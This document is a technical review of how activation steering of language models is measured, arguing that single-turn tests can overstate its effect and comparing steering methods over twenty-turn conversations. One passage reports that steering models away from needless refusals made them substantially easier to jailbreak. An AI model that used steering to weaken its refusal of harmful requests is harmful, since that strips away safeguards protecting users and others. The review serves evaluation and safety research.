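# Why single-turn evaluations may overstate the effectiveness of activation steering for language model behaviour

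## How activation steering works and how its effect is measured

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, without changing its trained parameters. In the most common version, a researcher finds a direction in the space of those numbers that is associated with a behaviour, such as flattery or refusal, and adds a multiple of it at each step of the writing. The main alternatives are prompting, which puts an instruction in the model's input, and fine-tuning, which trains the parameters further. Steering needs far less computation than fine-tuning and takes up no room in the prompt, and a single number sets its strength.

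*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning, traces activation steering to work on image generators in 2016. Researchers took the average difference between a network's internal representations of two groups of images and used it to change a visual attribute of the output. Work on steering vectors for language models followed in 2022, and many AI safety researchers took up the method from late 2023.

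Most tests of steering score one reply to one prompt. But people mostly use chat models in conversations, and a score from the first reply may not hold for the tenth. Single-turn tests may therefore make steering look more effective than it is. Experiments that followed steering over several turns support this only in part. Some found that the effect weakened, some found no loss, and one found larger effects in later turns. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experiments compared.

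### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a language model generates text. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors one layer after another. From the last vector, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A 300-token reply therefore takes 300 rounds.

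Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus the output of all the layers so far. The activations that steering changes are usually the values of this stream at one layer, for one token. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

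This additive design makes steering possible. Anything a researcher adds to the stream at layer 13 is still there at layer 14, unless some layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few components do remove information written by other layers to free up space, so additions usually persist but are not guaranteed to. Each layer also contains an attention mechanism, which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, so a change to one token's activations can reach the tokens after it.

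The usual explanation for why adding a vector produces flattery and not noise is that models represent many recognisable features, such as sentiment or truthfulness, roughly as directions in activation space. Distance along a direction corresponds to how strongly the feature is present. Braun reviews the evidence and concludes that the claim that practically all features work this way is almost certainly false. Still, enough features fit this description closely enough for steering to work some of the time.

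### Building a steering vector and adding it

*Activation Addition*, the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), is the simplest way to make a steering vector. It runs the model once on "Love" and once on "Hate", records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts one set from the other to get the vector. Adding this vector while the model continued a sentence beginning "I hate you because" turned the continuation into a declaration of love. When a vector for weddings was added to the older model GPT-2-XL at the best layer, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

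A single pair of texts differs in many ways besides the intended one. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which has become the standard method, averages over hundreds of pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, and they differ only in the final answer letter, which in one text picks the behaviour of interest and in the other its opposite. The researchers record the activation at that letter and take the mean difference over all *n* pairs:

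v = (1/n) × Σ (activation with the behaviour − activation with its opposite)

While the model writes, they add the vector to the residual stream at the chosen layer:

h' = h + αv

Here, h is the model's activation before steering, h' is the activation after steering, and α is the steering strength. A negative α steers the model away from the behaviour.

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the stream had two dimensions and that the target were a cheerful tone. In one pair of texts the cheerful version gives the activation (7, 1) and the gloomy version (5, 2), a difference of (2, −1). Another pair gives (6, 3) and (4, 2), a difference of (2, 1). The mean of the two differences is v = (2, 0). The pairs disagreed about the second coordinate, and it has cancelled out, which is the point of using many pairs. Now the model is writing a reply and reaches h = (3, 4). With α = 1.5 the steered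 activation is

h' = (3, 4) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (6, 4)

and the remaining layers work from (6, 4).

CAA adds the same amount regardless of h. If the model had already been writing cheerfully, at (7, 4), the same step would have moved it to (10, 4), well past both cheerful examples. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists as a major limitation of CAA that it does not account for how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context. This limitation matters more in a conversation, where the context keeps changing, than in a test with one prompt.

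A value of α means little outside its own paper, because papers can scale the steering vector differently. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, rescale the vector to length 1 and then multiply it by the length of the activation it acts on. The activation (3, 4) has length 5, so a strength of 0.6 on their scale adds 3 units and gives the same (6, 4) as α = 1.5 did above. They do this because activations differ greatly in size between layers and models, and a fixed amount that is trivial in one place would be overwhelming in another.

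Before testing a steering vector, researchers must choose an operating point, which consists of the layer, the strength and the token positions at which to steer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 on 50 questions they had not used to construct the vector. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the effect peaked around layer 13. They steered at every token after the user's prompt and capped the strength because larger multipliers made the text noticeably worse, as judged by both human readers and the model that rated it. At layer 13, steering with the sycophancy vector at α = 2 led Llama 2 to praise a user's plan to eat only dessert at every meal, while α = −2 led it to advise against the plan.

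### A single-turn test, step by step

Wu and colleagues test steering on 500 concepts, such as mentions of rental services or islands, one at a time. The steered model has to bring the concept into its answer to an ordinary request on an unrelated subject.

For each concept, they draw ten requests from a public collection and generate replies of up to 128 tokens at 14 different strengths. They use five of the requests to pick the best strength and the other five to calculate the score. The best of 14 noisy results looks better than it really is, and scoring on fresh requests removes this bias. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, a broader test suite that borrows the AxBench scoring rule, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead choose the strength on the full set of English prompts, and acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic.

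An LLM judge, which is a language model that rates replies against written instructions, then gives each reply three ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

- Concept: is the concept present in the reply? The judge sees the reply and the concept, and has instructions to ignore grammar and logic.
- Instruction relevance: is the reply about what the user asked? The judge sees the reply and the request.
- Fluency: does the text read naturally? The judge sees only the reply.

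The judge gives each rating in a separate call because a single combined rating failed in trials. In those trials, the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the reply followed the request. Without a separate fluency rating, disconnected fragments, some about islands and some about the request, could get full marks.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of concept (C), instruction relevance (I) and fluency (F):

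overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Under the harmonic mean, three ratings of 2 give an overall score of 2. If one of them drops to 1, the score is 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. Very low ratings reduce it much further. If a reply scores 2 on concept and relevance but only 0.1 on fluency, its overall score is 3 / (½ + ½ + 10) ≈ 0.27, and at a fluency of 0.01 it is about 0.03. The formula is undefined when a rating is exactly 0, and Yang and colleagues specify that the overall score is then 0. An ordinary average would give 1.33 out of 2 to an unreadable reply that scored 0 on fluency and 2 on the other two ratings.

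Since the ratings are whole numbers, a reply scores either 0 or at least 1. AxBench's version of plain difference-of-means steering averaged 0.239 across two models and four layers (prompting reached 0.894), so fewer than a quarter of the steered replies can have been rated above 0 on all three counts.

Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 replies on the same three scales as the judge. The people ranked the five methods in the same order as the judge did, but agreement on individual replies was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.55 for concept and only 0.19 for fluency. People gave the top fluency mark to 77% of the replies, while the judge gave the middle mark to more than half. Comparisons between two conditions under one judge are therefore more reliable than claims about what share of replies was fluent.

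Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of the target behaviour each answer showed, from 1 to 10, regardless of the answer's quality. This kind of rating is a trait score. A joint score is the share of replies that both show the target behaviour and remain fluent. The two scores can lead to very different conclusions about the same replies.

### What a conversation adds

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. In a single-turn test, the steering vector acts on a prompt that someone else wrote. From the second turn onwards, the input also contains the model's own earlier replies, which steering has already shaped. Language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so a cheerful first answer can make a cheerful second answer more likely, even if the experimenter switches steering off in between. Faults can carry over in the same way. If the steered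 model repeated a phrase in the first turn, it may copy that phrase in the second.

Steering also changes the user's messages. A user who has just received extravagant praise for a business plan may ask for more praise, or may become suspicious and ask what is wrong with the plan. Either way, the steered model now has to answer a question that the unsteered model would not have faced. The conversation history the model draws on also grows, and by turn 10 some of it may counteract the steering vector, while α stays at the value the experimenter set at the start.

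*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), which steered Llama-3.1-8B in emotional and negotiation dialogues, shows one way to study these influences. It includes conversations with steering throughout, with no steering, with steering that starts partway, and with steering that stops partway. If the behaviour continues after steering stops, the earlier conversation is sustaining it.

### The steering effect at each turn

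Let S(t) be the average score of the steered model at turn t, and U(t) the average score of the unsteered baseline, which is the same model in the same setting at the same turn. The steering effect at turn t is

E(t) = S(t) − U(t)

and retention is the effect at a later turn divided by the effect at turn 1, E(t) / E(1).

An invented test makes the definitions concrete. A judge rates cheerfulness from 0 to 10 over five turns, with these averages:

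| Turn | Steered | Unsteered | Steering effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 3.00 | 4.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 6.75 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 88% |
| 3 | 6.50 | 3.50 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 63% |
| 5 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 2.0 | 50% |

The effect has halved, from 4 to 2, although the steered score has fallen only from 7 to 6 and looks stable on its own. Using the turn-1 baseline throughout would also overstate retention, because 6 minus 3 gives an effect of 3, which is 75% of the original effect instead of 50%.

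Yang and colleagues use a ratio of the same form to compare languages. They divide the gain from steering in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish by the gain in English. They measure each gain against the unsteered model in the same language, because absolute scores can differ between languages for reasons unrelated to steering. The same reasoning applies to turns, so the effect at each turn should be measured against the unsteered model at that turn. Retention doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a method that barely works at turn 1 can still retain all of its effect. The ratio is also unstable when E(1) is close to zero.

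The table doesn't show what text preceded the replies at turn 5. If each version of the model has been continuing its own conversation, the difference of 2 is the total effect, which includes how steering changed the model's earlier replies and the user's messages. If both versions answer after the same fixed history, the difference between them is the current-reply effect, which includes only the vector's effect on the current reply. At turn 1 there is no history, so the two effects are equal.

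Suppose the experimenter takes the histories from the steered and the unsteered conversations and has both versions of the model write the fifth reply to each. Cheerfulness comes out as follows:

| Fifth reply | After the unsteered conversation | After the steered conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| With steering | 5.5 | 6.0 |

The total effect runs from the top left cell to the bottom right: 6 − 4 = 2. After the steered conversation, the current-reply effect is 6 − 5 = 1, and the other point comes from the history, which lifts even an unsteered reply from 4 to 5. After the unsteered conversation, the current-reply effect is 5.5 − 4 = 1.5. So there is no single current-reply effect at turn 5. It depends on the history, and an experiment has to state which history it used. (It also has to state what happened to the KV cache, the stored results from earlier tokens,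 which can carry steering forward even where the wording of the history is the same.)

The total effect is the relevant measure for deciding whether to deploy a steered model, since users will experience the whole conversation. However, this effect can persist over many turns even if the vector does almost nothing after turn 3, provided the earlier replies maintain the tone. Testing whether the vector itself has stopped working therefore requires measuring the current-reply effect.

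### What it means for a single-turn test to overstate

A single-turn result overstates the effect of steering when the effect at turn 1 is larger than the average over the conversations in which the steering will be used. In the invented test, the effect averages 3 over five turns, so if all conversations last five turns, the single-turn result of 4 is too high by a third.

Real conversations vary in length, so the average effect depends on how they are weighted. Suppose half end after one reply, which scores 4, and half run to five replies, which average 3. Averaging within each conversation first gives (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5. Counting every reply equally gives 19 / 6, or about 3.2, because the long conversations contribute more replies. Both methods are defensible, but the first measures the effect in an average conversation and the second measures it in an average reply. With either method,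 the turn-1 score can accurately describe a steering method's effect in a service where people ask one question and leave, but misrepresent it in a service for long emotional conversations. A low score at the final turn isn't enough to show that the turn-1 score overstates the average effect, since the effect might have risen above its starting value in the middle of the conversation.

Common tuning practice gives some reason to expect single-turn evaluations to overstate steering's effectiveness. Xenos and colleagues tuned each method on the opening reply of their conversations (their turn 0), and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also chose its operating points from single-turn results. This is a fair way to test whether single-turn settings transfer, but it selects the strength that did best at turn 1, which is not necessarily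 the best strength for turn 10.

There are four ways in which the later effect can fall short, and they call for different remedies.

A steered trait can fade over a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) puts ten AxBench requests into one conversation and steers every token, using a method that learns from single replies. On a scale from 0 to 2, the concept score was 1.13 at turn 2 and 0.69 at turn 10. To control for the difficulty of the requests, the experiment also gave them to the steered model one at a time. Over turns 2 to 10, the model scored 0.65 lower in the conversation than on the same requests given separately, so the conversation itself lowered the score. Steering still had an effect at the end of the conversation, where the unsteered model scored only 0.16.

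The effect can also reverse, so that the steered model shows less of the trait than the unsteered one. If the steered model in the invented test had scored 3 at turn 5 against a baseline of 4, the effect would be −1 and retention −25%. Averaging can hide reversals, because if half the conversations have an effect of 4 and the other half −4, the mean is zero, just as it would be if the effect had disappeared in all of them. Small reversals also appear in single-turn data. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues found that adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, whereas adding the sycophancy vector lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60, though a shift of 0.03 over 50 questions is too small to draw conclusions from.

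A third possibility is that the trait persists while the text deteriorates. In the 20-turn conversations of Xenos and colleagues, the share of CAA replies that expressed the concept was 51% over the first three turns and 50% over the last three, but the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13% as the model began to repeat itself. The unsteered model stayed fluent and expressed the concept in 2% of replies at both ends. After subtracting that 2% baseline, retention is 98% on the concept score (48 points out of 49). On the joint score, which fell from 36% to 10%, retention is only 24% (8 points out of 34), so an evaluation that scored only the concept would have missed the deterioration.

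Finally, the unsteered baseline can move towards the target. The steered model may stay at 7 out of 10 while the unsteered model becomes more cheerful over the conversation, rising from 3 to 6, so the effect shrinks from 4 to 1. Whether this is a failure depends on what the steering was for, because the user still gets a cheerful assistant but would have got nearly the same one without steering. Some baselines rise for purely mechanical reasons. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tracks how often a reply reuses sentences or runs of four words from earlier turns. Both measures tend to rise as the history gets longer because there is more text to match, so the paper also reports the unsteered figures.

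The steered model's score can fall while the unsteered model's score rises. In the invented test, the effect shrank by 2 points between turn 1 and turn 5 because the steered model's cheerfulness score fell from 7 to 6 and the unsteered model's rose from 3 to 4. A stronger vector might restore the lost cheerfulness, at some risk to fluency, but it would not stop the baseline from rising.

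## What single-turn tests already miss within one reply

A single-turn test can overstate how well steering works even for the one reply it scores. For example, a vector that changes which answer letter a model picks may have much less effect on the model's open-ended answers. Errors like this don't depend on the length of a conversation, though at least one later paper has treated them as if they did.

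### Answer letters and written answers

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, set out to explain why reports about steering were so inconsistent. They blamed the tests and proposed four requirements for better ones:

- The model should answer freely, as it will in use, instead of choosing between listed options.
- The score should reflect the probabilities the model gives to possible words, and not only the words that one run happened to produce.
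- Scores should allow comparison between behaviours. Counting words such as "bride" works for a vector about weddings, but more abstract behaviours have no such vocabulary.
- The test should include the unsteered model, which may already show the behaviour.

They illustrated the first requirement with corrigibility, meaning a model's willingness to let people change or correct it. They steered the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with a CAA vector at α = 2, under a system prompt that told the model never to let a user change it. The user asked it to authorise a change that would make it speak more formally. When the question listed "yes" as option A and "no" as option B, the steered model chose "yes". When the researchers removed the options and changed nothing else, it wrote that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

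This is perhaps unsurprising, since a multiple-choice test closely resembles the questions CAA uses to build its vectors. But the example has only one randomly sampled reply per format, so it shows that the two formats can give different results but not how often this happens.

Scoring one sampled reply can also understate a steering effect. In a second example, Pres and colleagues steered the model towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. In the sampled reply, it chose the later car, so a judge would have recorded a failure. At the deciding word, the steered model gave "latter" and "immediate" a probability of 0.39 each, and "shorter" and "short" another 0.16 between them. More than half of all runs would therefore have turned towards the immediate option at that point. None of the unsteered model's ten most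 likely words favoured that option.

### Reading the likelihood results

In the main experiment, the model writes nothing. Pres and colleagues assembled three datasets, for truthfulness, myopia and corrigibility, from 50 open-ended prompts. GPT-4 wrote two continuations for each prompt, one that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Compute the log-likelihood of every continuation, with and without steering. This is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token.
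2. Rescale the steered and unsteered values separately. The reference point for each is the average of its most likely opposing continuation and its least likely matching one.
3. Select the cases in which the unsteered model leaned least towards the behaviour, which are the least likely matching continuations and the most likely opposing ones. Do this for 25%, 50% and 75% of the continuations.
4. Average the change that steering makes in each group.

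In an invented example of the first step, a continuation has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Its likelihood is their product, 0.02, and its log-likelihood is about −3.9. If steering raises the last probability to 0.2, the log-likelihood rises to about −3.2. The second step rescales these values into different units, so the published figures cannot be converted back into probabilities.

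The rows for CAA with the corrigibility vector and for inference-time intervention (ITI) show how much the results vary. ITI shifts the output of selected attention components in a "truthful" direction.

| Method and target | Share of continuations | Rise in matching continuations | Fall in opposing continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, truthfulness | 25% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| ITI, truthfulness | 75% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
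| CAA, corrigibility | 25% | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, corrigibility | 75% | −0.01 | 0.003 |

ITI made true continuations more likely and false ones less likely, which together widened the gap between them by 0.16 in the hardest quarter of cases. The corrigibility vector never made corrigible continuations more likely. It made opposing ones less likely in the hardest quarter, but over 75% of the data the net change was about zero. The myopia vector made both myopic and farsighted continuations less likely, the farsighted ones by slightly more.

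Pres and colleagues conclude that CAA performs worse than earlier work reported. The evidence supports this as a statement about consistency, but it does not show how much too high the earlier figures were, because a rescaled log-likelihood and the probability of an answer letter are different quantities. The results table has no error bars, and a quarter of 50 prompts is only 12 or 13. The researchers also acknowledge that text written by GPT-4 may be unlike anything Llama 2 would write, so the test does not fully meet their requirement of open-ended generation.

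### A citation that claims too much

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* observes that nearly all evaluations of steering use single-turn prompts, and cites Pres and colleagues as having demonstrated that such evaluations "systematically overestimate steering effectiveness". Pres and colleagues did not demonstrate this, because every prompt in their paper is a single user message, in the corrigibility and myopia examples as well as in the three datasets. They therefore had no later turns to show that the first-turn results were too high.

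The paper compares answer formats and ways of scoring. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, accurately cite it as a source of criteria such as open-ended generation and informative baselines. The mistaken citation does not affect the other paper's results, which come from conversations of five and ten turns. However, the miscited paper does not provide earlier support for the claim that single-turn tests overstate the effectiveness of steering.

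### The same vector on different inputs

An average over many prompts can also conceal how differently steering works from one prompt to the next. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied CAA to 40 multiple-choice datasets with two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question they took the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answer options:

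m = score of the matching answer − score of the opposite answer

They measured m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. Its slope is the steerability. If m were −1 at a strength of −1, 0.5 without steering and 2 at a strength of 1, the steerability would be 1.5. A negative slope means the vector pushes the answer in the wrong direction.

Tan and colleagues found that steerability varied widely between questions in every dataset. Each dataset included some questions where steering had the opposite of its intended effect, and in several datasets these made up almost half of the questions. Part of the variation came from the position of the answer that matched the target behaviour. For example, steering worked better on one corrigibility dataset when that answer was B, and on a self-awareness dataset when it was A. The researchers had balanced the answer positions when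 they built the vectors, but this did not remove the bias.

These figures are for answer letters, and the share of inputs that steering pushes the wrong way may well differ for written replies. But if this variation carries over, it matters more in a conversation than in a single exchange. Suppose that steering pushes one reply in ten the wrong way, independently of the others. A single-turn test would correctly report a per-reply success rate of 90%. But only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of ten-turn conversations would have no wrong-way replies, even if the steering effect did not weaken. A service that needs every reply to show the trait would therefore do much worse than the single-turn figure suggests.

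Tan and colleagues also changed the context by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the user's message. Datasets that responded well to steering with the original prompts mostly still did with the altered ones (rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen), but average steerability fell. Vectors also transferred slightly better between settings where the unsteered model behaved similarly. A growing conversation changes the context too, so these results give some reason to expect steering to lose effectiveness in later turns. The evidence is weak, because an added instruction is not a conversation and the link with the unsteered model's behaviour was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46).

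Researchers involved in this work and in that of Pres and colleagues later recommended more realistic tests of steering, including multi-turn dialogue, which implies that steering still needed to be tested in conversations.

### Side effects

By 2026, steering tests commonly used written replies, and much of the newer work measures what else changes when the target behaviour does. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of the Gemma 2 model. They measured the target concept and eleven possible side effects, including changes in fluency, mathematics, social bias and the refusal of harmless requests. The strongest steering method raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 points out of a possible 2, but the eleven other measures fell by an average of 12% of their range.

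No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without also causing more side effects. To check whether this result depended on weighting all eleven measures equally, Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them, and in about 90% when nearly all the weight fell on a few measures.

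Their tests in other languages come closest to showing what happens when the context changes. The table shows the results for plain difference-of-means steering on the smaller model, relative to the unsteered model in the same language.

| Change caused by steering (scale 0 to 2) | English | Average of four other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in concept | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Loss in relevance to the request | 0.27 | 0.61 |
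| Loss in fluency | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The concept appeared just as strongly, but the damage to the text more than doubled. Only 46% of the gain in the overall score remained, compared with 100% for prompting. CAA showed the same pattern in the 20-turn conversations described earlier, where the concept persisted but fluency collapsed. Seeing it here in single replies suggests that an unfamiliar context may be enough to cause it, even when no earlier mistakes have built up.

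Some side effects stay hidden unless the test includes hostile prompts. Goyal and Daumé steered models of up to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They then checked whether the models kept their general abilities and still refused harmful requests, both with and without a jailbreak (a text designed to get around a model's safeguards) placed before the request. All the steering methods did well on general abilities and largely preserved refusals of harmful requests without a jailbreak, but they made the models substantially easier to jailbreak. This happened even with methods that Goyal and Daumé had set up to preserve refusals. None of the 12 earlier works they surveyed had included a check of this kind.

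Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, looked for side effects across 17 datasets. They steered three models on harmfulness, hallucination or bias, and measured how much the scores on all the other subjects changed. Their summary measure squares each change before averaging, so an improvement on one dataset cannot cancel a decline on another. Reasoning scores hardly changed, but scores for social behaviours such as sycophancy shifted considerably, falling by 76% in the worst case. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* points out, however, that Siu and colleagues did not assess whether the steered text remained coherent.

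A test that measures only the target behaviour misses side effects, so it overstates the usefulness of the steered model from the first reply onwards. The measured effect on the target can still be correct. For example, a model steered away from needless refusals does refuse less.

### Recovery in the middle of a reply

A reply can also change course before it ends. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models 38 practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated subject. They obtained their vectors from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features. For each feature, they set the strength so that the model's first attempt at an answer would score about 30 out of 100. They steered at every token throughout the reply.

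In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was steered with a vector for human body positions. It began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75, although the second still included an out-of-place law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and in 3.8% of all replies the final attempt was better than the first. The rate of successful restarts was below 1% in the four smaller models. None of 7,892 replies without steering contained a restart, so the steering caused them. The result does not depend on the sparse autoencoder, because vectors built from the activations of Wikipedia article titles gave a rate of 3.6% (95% confidence interval 2.0% to 6.5%).

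The 3.8% includes only replies that openly announce a new start. McKenzie and colleagues also tried to count silent recoveries, but gave up when their judge counted far more of them than a human rater did. On the other hand, they chose concrete subjects unrelated to the question because models seldom detect more abstract steering as abnormal. A vector for warmth or honesty, which they did not test, might trigger far fewer restarts.

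A short reply limit could hide recoveries, because a steered reply may stay off topic past the limit and then recover. Yang and colleagues, like AxBench before them, capped the replies they sent to the judge at 128 tokens, or roughly 500 characters of English. McKenzie and colleagues collected steered replies that had stayed off topic for 500 to 2,000 characters and had the unsteered model continue them. It restarted in 7% of cases after 500 characters and in 11% to 14% after longer openings.

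This would make the steered concept look stronger than it is in the complete reply and make the reply look less relevant to the question, so the overall score could be too high or too low. The error is probably small. Even if every successful restart in Llama-3.3-70B came after the limit and removed the concept completely, the error would affect fewer than 4 replies in 100. Yang and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models, in which successful restarts are even rarer.

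In the same experiment, the unsteered model restarted more often than the steered one, which restarted on only 2% to 3% of the same prompts. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and continued steering makes corrections rarer and less successful. In a conversation, an off-topic earlier reply could have the same effect. An instruction to get back on track after going off topic also raised the restart rate of the steered Llama-3.3-70B from 7.4% to 31.7%. A user could easily write something similar in a second message, which a single-turn test doesn't include.

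Steering does not seem to weaken just because a reply is long. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models away from expressing doubt, and tracks the effect through long answers by counting paragraphs that begin with a marker of doubt. Steering removed 99% to 100% of these at every position up to the 50th paragraph. A random vector of the same magnitude, added in the same places, left the count close to that of the unsteered model. The measure covers only how paragraphs begin.

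However, a lasting effect may not require lasting steering. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering only at the start of a reply, sometimes at a single token, often preserves much of the effect of steering throughout. Either the early change persists in the model's internal state, or the first steered words influence the rest of the text. The paper's behavioural experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. A distinction like the one between the total effect and the current-reply effect therefore applies within a single reply, because a strong trait in the last sentence does not prove that steering at that point is causing it.

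### Test format and missing conversation

A single-turn test can therefore overstate how well steering works for two separate reasons. It may misrepresent the first reply because it asks for a multiple-choice letter instead of prose, cuts the text short or ignores side effects. Or it may measure the first reply accurately, but steering may work less well in later replies. A better single-turn test can correct the first error, but detecting the second requires testing later turns.

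Suppose steering raises the share of answers showing a trait by 30 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. The increase is 20 points in written first replies and 15 points averaged over ten turns of conversation. Of the 15-point gap between the multiple-choice and conversation results, 10 points come from the format and 5 from the missing conversation. A researcher who compared only those two results would attribute all 15 points to the missing conversation. The two errors can also have opposite signs. If the average over ten turns were 25 points, the multiple-choice result would still overstate the effect, but the written first reply would understate it.

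Separating them requires written replies at turn 1 and at later turns, with the same length limit, judge and scoring rules. Pres and colleagues, Tan and colleagues and the later work on side effects all compare conditions within a single turn, so their results bear on the 10 points in this example but not the 5.

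## Six steering methods followed over twenty turns

Xenos and colleagues scored replies throughout 20-turn conversations, using the same judge and a 300-token limit for every reply. They steered the model Qwen3-8B towards five AxBench concepts: textures, drug regulation, negative criticism of art, mathematics, and islands and other places. Each concept had six opening requests, which gave 30 conversations per method.

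The opening request worked like an ordinary single-turn test. (The paper numbers the turns 0 to 19; this report numbers them 1 to 20.) From turn 2 onwards, the user's messages followed a fixed script, whatever the model had written. Like "can you say more about that?", they referred to earlier text without naming a subject, so the model needed the conversation history to answer them. Steering stayed on throughout, and the model kept its KV cache from one turn to the next. The researchers tuned every steering method on the first reply alone.

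### How the methods differ

CAA removes accidental differences between the texts only if those differences cancel out across the pairs. If every cheerful text in the earlier example had been shorter than its gloomy counterpart, the vector would also have encoded brevity, and steering would have shortened the replies.

Contrastive covariance steering (CCS), developed by Xenos and colleagues, tries to filter out such extras by comparing the target concept with many others. It subtracts the average activation across all the concepts from the target's average. It then looks for directions along which the target's activations are large and those of the other concepts are small, and keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. Suppose the difference is (2, 1). Along the first coordinate, the average squared distance from the common centre is 5 for the target and 1 for the other concepts.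 Along the second, it is 4 for the target and 6 for the others. If we ignore any correlation between the coordinates and weight the target and the other concepts equally, the first coordinate scores 5 − 1 = 4 and the second 4 − 6 = −2. If CCS keeps one direction, it keeps the first, and the steering vector becomes (2, 0).

In a single-turn test of this idea, the researchers drew about 90% of the example texts from one topic. Compared with the natural mix of topics, scores fell by 46% for a vector without the filter and by 12% for CCS.

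The other four methods were:

- RepE, which adds a vector along the one direction in which the target texts lie furthest from the average of the contrasting texts.
- PCA, which adds a vector built from the directions in which the target texts vary most among themselves.
- SEA, which keeps the parts of an activation that align with the target and removes those that align with the contrasting texts.
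- Linear-AcT, which rescales and shifts each coordinate, at several layers, so that ordinary activations are distributed like those of the target texts.

### Scores at the start and the end

A reply passes the joint score if the judge gives it at least 1 out of 2 for each of concept and fluency. The start figures average turns 1 to 3 and the end figures average turns 18 to 20, so each percentage comes from 90 replies. The last two columns subtract the unsteered model's 2% from the joint score and calculate retention.

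| Method | Concept | Fluent | Both | Effect on joint score, in points | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% | 91 → 78 | 86% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% | 50 → 35 | 70% |
| CAA | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% | 34 → 8 | 24% |
| RepE | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% | 15% → 2% | 13 → 0 | 0% |
| PCA | 9% → 4% | 100% → 100% | 9% → 4% | 7 → 2 | 29% |
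| SEA | 2% → 0% | 100% → 98% | 2% → 0% | 0 → −2 | undefined |
| Unsteered | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% | | |

(A system prompt naming the concept went from 91% to 71% on the joint score.)

RepE was producing almost no usable text by the end, but it retained 114% of its effect on the concept score, so a test that ignored fluency would rank it as the most durable of the six methods. Among the CAA replies that expressed the concept, the share that were fluent fell from 71% at the start to 20% at the end. The share of all CAA replies that were neither fluent nor on the concept rose from 20% to about 47%.

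CCS also deteriorated. The concept appeared slightly more often at the end, but the share of fluent replies fell by 15 points.

PCA and SEA had too little effect at the start for their retention to mean much. PCA's 7 points amount to about six replies out of 90. The paper's single-turn tuning on the same model set SEA's strength to 0.1 for four of the five concepts, on a scale where 1 is the full edit. SEA's near-perfect fluency probably reflects how little it changed.

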